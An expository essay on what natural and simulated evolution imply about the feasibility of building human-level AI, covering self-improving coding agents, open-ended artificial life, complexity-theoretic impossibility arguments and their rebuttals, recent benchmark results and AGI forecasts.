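A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They began with one coding agent, a language model with two simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent analysed its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive.

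After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents improved less when the original agent made all the changes, and when the system always built on the latest version instead of drawing on the archive. Both self-improvement and a varied archive seem to have helped.

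Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to evolving the method of improvement, because an agent that writes better code may also be better at improving itself. But selection changed only the tools and procedures around the language model. The model that rewrote the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same. In Hannun's terms, only the reproduction step evolved. The first agent was deliberately simple, which left plenty of room for easy gains. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes another coding agent that improves itself through evolution.

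### Why artificial worlds stop producing anything new

Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, but artificial worlds have tended to run out of novelty. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, programs competed for computer memory. Parasites soon evolved that used their neighbours' copying instructions, followed by hosts that could resist them, though Ray had specified neither in advance. Later changes were much less interesting, and other artificial worlds have followed much the same pattern.

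One reason is that the organisms complete every task their world rewards. Avida rewarded nine tasks, and in the line of descent that Lenski and colleagues traced, programs were performing all nine before the end of the run. After that, they could gain only by copying themselves more efficiently. Gutai and Gorochowski argue that fixed goals of this kind are why evolutionary programs tend to settle on a final solution and stop. In nature, each new species changes the world for others by becoming their food, predator or home.

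A fixed goal can also trap a search at a local optimum. If a programmer rewards a two-legged robot for the distance it covers, the first successful robots fall towards the finishing line. Robots learning to balance would at first cover less ground.

Copying errors set another limit. At Avida's error rates, a program of 50 instructions has about an 80% chance of copying itself without a single-instruction error. For a program of 1,000 instructions, the chance is only about 7%, so programs would lose useful instructions almost as fast as selection could collect them. Complex organisms need more accurate copying, which has to either evolve or come from the programmer.

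Hannun lists several explanations for the growth of complexity in nature. One is that organisms may drift towards it by chance, even if nothing pushes them that way. But drift is slow, because getting ten times as far from the start of a random walk typically takes a hundred times as many steps.

Researchers have tried several remedies. Novelty search selects for behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour, whether or not it is closer to the goal. It did better on the two-legged walking task than selection for distance, because a robot that fell over in a new way could still become a parent. Most new behaviours are useless, so later methods keep the best performer of each kind. AlphaEvolve stores its programs partly on this principle. Adding a part to a network usually makes the network worse at first, so a method called NEAT protects new designs by having them compete only with similar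 networks for a time.

A newer idea is to let a language model judge which results are interesting. This may keep a search productive for longer, but the model's judgement comes from human writing, so it would do little to show what evolution can achieve unaided. Researchers also disagree about how to define open-ended evolution, which makes it hard to tell whether any remedy has fully worked. Eighty rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine are too few to tell whether its progress would continue.

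### How near evolution has come without a trained model

Simulated evolution that starts without a trained model has not come close to general intelligence. It has produced programs that compare strings of digits, simulated bodies that walk, networks that each play one video game, and a weak predictor of text. None has anything like a crow's range of abilities. The systems that now solve open problems in mathematics all start with a language model already trained by gradient descent.

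However, the experiments have been tiny compared with natural evolution. Each run of Avida executed about 10^10 instructions, roughly 10^31 times fewer than the operations Cotra estimated for animal evolution. An Avida instruction takes more than one computer operation, but allowing for that would hardly change the comparison. With this little computation, a mind was unlikely to emerge, so its absence is only weak evidence that blind selection can't produce one.

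The stalled worlds are more troubling for the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because many stopped producing anything new while they still had computing time left. A better test would start from random networks in a world where the problems keep getting harder, use no language models or human text, and measure how the organisms' abilities grow as computation increases a thousandfold. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for this test while they can use the same computers to train useful systems by gradient descent.

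## From what evolution did to what engineers can do

Companies now train their best AI systems by gradient descent instead of repeating evolution. Evolution's achievements are relevant to the prospects of these systems only if they also indicate how difficult the problem is for engineers. The argument from problem difficulty assumes that they do. It holds that if evolution could produce human intelligence without extraordinary luck, building a machine with the same abilities is not extremely difficult. Evolution and engineers work in very different ways, so evidence from fossils and octopuses can't confirm this assumption.

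### Two very different designers

In vertebrate eyes, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. Evolution can't transfer the octopus's design to vertebrates, and reversing the vertebrate retina in small steps would presumably ruin the animals' sight along the way. An engineer who had seen both designs could copy the octopus's.

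Engineers also don't need their products to survive and reproduce. AI Impacts points out that brains evolved under tight limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, since one cycle does very little and a brain has billions of neurons working at once, but engineers clearly have design options that evolution lacked.

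Evolution's great advantage over engineers was its number of attempts. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A million researchers who each ran one experiment a day for a century would complete fewer than 4 × 10^10. They would have to learn vastly more from each attempt, or start much closer to the goal. Baum himself argued that even evolution had too few attempts to search by brute force.

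Evolution also had a perfect testing ground in the physical world, which nobody had to program. An engineer has to invent a test for the ability she wants, and a system may pass it without having that ability, as Tryon's bright rats did.

Evolution required no understanding of what it produced. Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, considers thinking machines obviously possible because he regards people as such machines. But he argues that anyone who wants to make a human-like mind will find it extremely useful to work out the brain's evolved programs first, and that these programs are full of powerful tricks and shortcuts. If engineers had to identify every trick before they could build anything, the job might take centuries.

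Training a network avoids much of this work. Hannun suspects that intelligence is too complex to design by hand, and says researchers typically don't know why one network is more accurate than another. They set up a search and keep what works, so, like evolution, they don't need to understand the result. They can also get stuck, as evolution can. Hannun warns that researchers follow trends, which can leave a whole field improving a mediocre approach because every small departure from it looks worse at first.

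### Flight and wheels

Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so it evidently didn't take extraordinary luck. People still needed thousands of years to achieve it. Modern aircraft are far faster than any bird, but birds still outperform them in other ways. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping, fuelled only by its own fat. Nobody has built an aircraft of that size that could do the same, or any aircraft that grows itself as a bird does.

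The wheel has the opposite history. People have used wheeled vehicles for more than 5,000 years, yet no animal has wheels. Many bacteria swim by spinning a filament with a tiny rotary motor, so evolution can make a rotating joint at the scale of molecules. In a large animal, however, blood vessels and nerves would have to cross the joint, where they would twist and tear. A partly formed wheel would also be useless, and even a complete one would be of little use on ground without roads.

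Something can be easy for evolution and hard for engineers, or the reverse. Evolution needs a series of steps, each useful and within what a body can grow. Engineers need parts they can make and test separately, and they can change the surroundings to suit the product, as they do when they build roads for cars.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because selection had improved perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people aren't yet very good at it. If he was right, abilities with a long history in animals are likely to be difficult for engineers to reproduce.

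These cases give the premise about engineers some support, but don't make it very precise. Flight shows that engineers can eventually match what evolution mainly achieved there, using a different method. It also shows that a "not extremely difficult" problem can still take many centuries for people who lack the right tools. We have to look at engineers' work on intelligence to find out whether they have the right tools for it, unless someone can show in advance that the work must fail.

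### A theorem about learning

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that people can't feasibly create human-like or human-level AI by machine learning. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that such a system is possible in principle. Their claim is that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

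They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect flawless examples of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any method of learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves acceptably slightly more often than random choice would. In symbols, the program A has to satisfy:

chance that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

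Here s is a situation drawn at random and described in n bits, B_s is the set of things people might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but not faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if people might do any of four things out of a hundred, random choice succeeds 4% of the time, and a program that succeeded 5% of the time would pass. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't even have to find such a program every time.

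The proof compares her task with a puzzle about strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver must decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, knowing that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. On the standard but unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, nobody can solve it quickly in general.

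Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method. Someone could feed it the strings and labels, then test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect one must exist, and if many attempts never produced a program that did, there probably isn't one. Her method would solve Hirahara's puzzle efficiently. Since that is impossible, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have such a method, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

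Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary strings. Human behaviour is full of patterns, so a method could do well on it and still fail on arbitrary strings. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. The proof requires only that a computer can generate the examples efficiently, which doesn't exclude sentences that no person would say.

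The same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Guerzhoy points out that someone could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. Yet networks learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even imply that no machine can feasibly learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy concludes that the proof shows that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew, but doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

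A defender might answer that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, neither a machine nor a person without the key can predict the message, so this failure wouldn't make the machine less intelligent than a person.

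*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they appeal to, also treats the theorem as a flawed proof. Guerzhoy does not claim the opposite. He accepts that engineers may never find a learning method with the right inductive biases (built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others), and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable.

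### Would the theorem also rule out people?

The theorem doesn't apply directly to evolution, which never had to match a sample of human behaviour, since whatever the first humans did became human behaviour. But children face a task very similar to Dr. Ingenia's. They see a limited number of examples of what people do and learn to act acceptably in new situations. If no efficient method could learn actual human behaviour, children couldn't learn it either.

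The natural explanation is that children start with brains that selection has suited to the task. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues (2020) reject this kind of explanation as incomplete. They examine three theories in which evolution produced a mind that can think efficiently, and argue that each only moves the difficulty from thinking to evolution, which then has to find such a mind.

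They are right that someone needs to explain how evolution found human-level intelligence. But evolution did find it, so the difficulty can't have been insurmountable in the case that matters. If the work had grown exponentially, no available amount of computation would have been enough. For example, if the work doubled with each extra binary digit in the description of a situation, it would exceed 10^41 operations, Cotra's estimate for all animal brains in history, at 137 digits, or about 17 characters of text.

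Therefore, either evolution was extraordinarily lucky or the real problem is much easier than the worst case. The theorem gives no reason to think it was luck. If the real problem is easier, engineers may be able to use the same patterns in the world that made it easier for evolution and for children.

The theorem also sets a target that AGI doesn't have to meet. A machine that proves theorems and runs a business as well as a person has human-level performance even if it does both in ways no person would.

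### The argument from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for a different reason. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system made up of the brain, the body and their surroundings. Such a system has no fixed set of parts and rules, changes with its history, and keeps meeting conditions unlike any before, so they argue that nobody can write mathematics that reliably predicts it. Since computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer could ever have human-level intelligence.

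The inference from "we can't predict it" to "we can't build anything as capable" is weak. Farmers bred dairy cows without being able to predict a cow mathematically, and engineers build large networks without being able to predict in detail what they will do after training. As Chalmers replied to Plotnitsky, engineers don't have to copy the original.

If making a mind required a predictive model of one, evolution could not have made any, because it had no models. Landgrebe and Smith can avoid this consequence by limiting their claim to computers, on the grounds that evolution built living organisms, which aren't confined to running mathematics. Their argument would then allow for a breeder producing an octopus with human-level intelligence, and would rule out only a program that could match it.

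They then need to show that human-level performance requires an unpredictable living system, and some of their predictions have fared badly. They argued that machines would not master human language, but ChatGPT appeared within months of their book. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that in five-minute text chats with a person and GPT-4.5, people picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The chats were short, and the researchers had told the model to play a particular character. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right about a much narrower set of abilities, those that take years of involvement in a changing world.

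### What present systems can do

Language models have improved quickly on tests meant to be hard to pass with memorised answers. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the games came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects any model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and uses the lower one to compare models.

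The same model got both scores on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time. The higher score may be a reasonable measure of what engineers can build, because engineers also built the extra software. The lower score is the safer guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem without help designed by its developer. The foundation doesn't claim that either score makes Astra an AGI.

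METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

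METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, a rate that would be unacceptable for an employee given two-day assignments. The tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can check the result, so a long horizon there doesn't imply one in nursing or diplomacy.

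AI performance is still very uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The model did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected its results on both.

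In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom thought a uniformly human-level system was unlikely, except perhaps a close copy of a human brain, because software already far outperformed people in many fields. By the time a system matches people at the tasks it does worst, it will probably be much better than them at most others.

AI Impacts argues that current systems already do many human-like things to some degree, such as recognising images and writing, so it would be surprising if doing them at human level required completely different methods. This seems reasonable for abilities that have been improving steadily, but less convincing for anything that current systems can hardly do.

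### Forecasters and dissenters

Forecasts of AGI have moved much earlier over the past five years, according to a review by Sarma and colleagues that language models mostly drafted and people then checked. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Prediction markets and models based on computing power point to the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

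Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The same 2023 survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Describing the same milestone differently can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Company leaders know their own systems best, but the need to impress investors may bias their forecasts.

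More recent forecasts are just as far apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives 2050 as its expert panel's median date for AGI, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Its demanding definition requires a system to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent test results suggest that the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032.

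The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI. He has argued for many years that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples but fail unpredictably on others, and that engineers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are some evidence against this view, because the games were supposed to be unfamiliar, but they are not decisive, because developers had six months in which they could have trained their models on similar games. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also denies that language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence.

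Both expect machines to reach human level by other methods, so they disagree with the optimists about the method and the date. Someone could accept everything they say about language models and still accept the premise about engineers.

### Learning from evolved minds

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so their abilities come partly from the human minds that evolution produced. This affects what their success is evidence for.

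Learning from human text makes little difference to whether AGI is feasible, because the text exists and engineers are free to use it. If they build a system that matches people in virtually all domains, it will still be AGI even though it learned from books, since people also depend on other people's knowledge.

But the success of language models is very weak evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. If human intelligence were a fluke that happens on one planet in 10^1000, people on that planet would still have written billions of pages, and a network trained on them would learn just as much as it would if intelligence evolved easily.

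It also doesn't show that engineers could have found intelligence without evolution's help. The closest evidence for that comes from systems that learn without human examples. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules of the board game Go, and by playing against itself it became stronger than any human player. But Go has a few exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Nobody has found a comparable way to train a system for the full range of problems people face in life.

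Training on human text may also explain why engineers have got so far without the understanding that Tooby recommended. People's writing shows the results of many of the brain's tricks, such as guessing what a speaker means or noticing that a story doesn't make sense. A network that learns to predict this writing can pick up something like those tricks, even though nobody has described them. It will have more trouble with skills that people rarely put into words, such as keeping their balance or handling a slippery plate. These skills also have the longest evolutionary history.

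We could measure how much the models depend on human knowledge by training one only on text from before a certain date and seeing which later discoveries it could make. A model that had read nothing written after 1900 would be going well beyond its sources if it worked out relativity. If it only restated the physics of 1900, its dependence on human knowledge would look much more serious.

### What the evolutionary argument still adds

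Evidence from evolution changes our estimates less when we have direct evidence from engineering. Biological evidence raised Anna's estimate by 21 percentage points because she gave engineers a 90% chance of building AGI if intelligence was easy to evolve and only 20% if it was hard. Suppose she raises those figures to 95% and 80% because recent AI systems impress her. The same biological evidence would then raise her estimate by only 4.5 points, from 87.5% to 92%.

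If AI progress stalled for a decade, many people might decide that no machine can reach human-level intelligence. Evolution's example would then matter more again, because brains would be a reason to suspect that the method was wrong and the goal still possible, just as birds were a reason not to give up on flight when flapping failed.

The way brains evolved, and not only the fact that they exist, is evidence that engineers could design a mind. AI Impacts mentions hash functions, which turn any input into a short scrambled code. Given only the code, finding an input that produces it can be practically impossible, even though we know that one exists. Similar inputs give completely different codes, so a searcher can't tell whether she is getting closer. Evolution reached the human brain through a long series of working brains, many of them useful improvements on the last. Unless some of those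 steps took extraordinary luck, designing a mind is not hard in the way that reversing a hash function is.

Brains also show that current methods are far from the best possible. By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train language models on trillions. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because selection built a great deal into the child. But it shows that a physical system can learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words that models are trained on, so engineers have a reason to look for better learning methods even if the present ones keep working.
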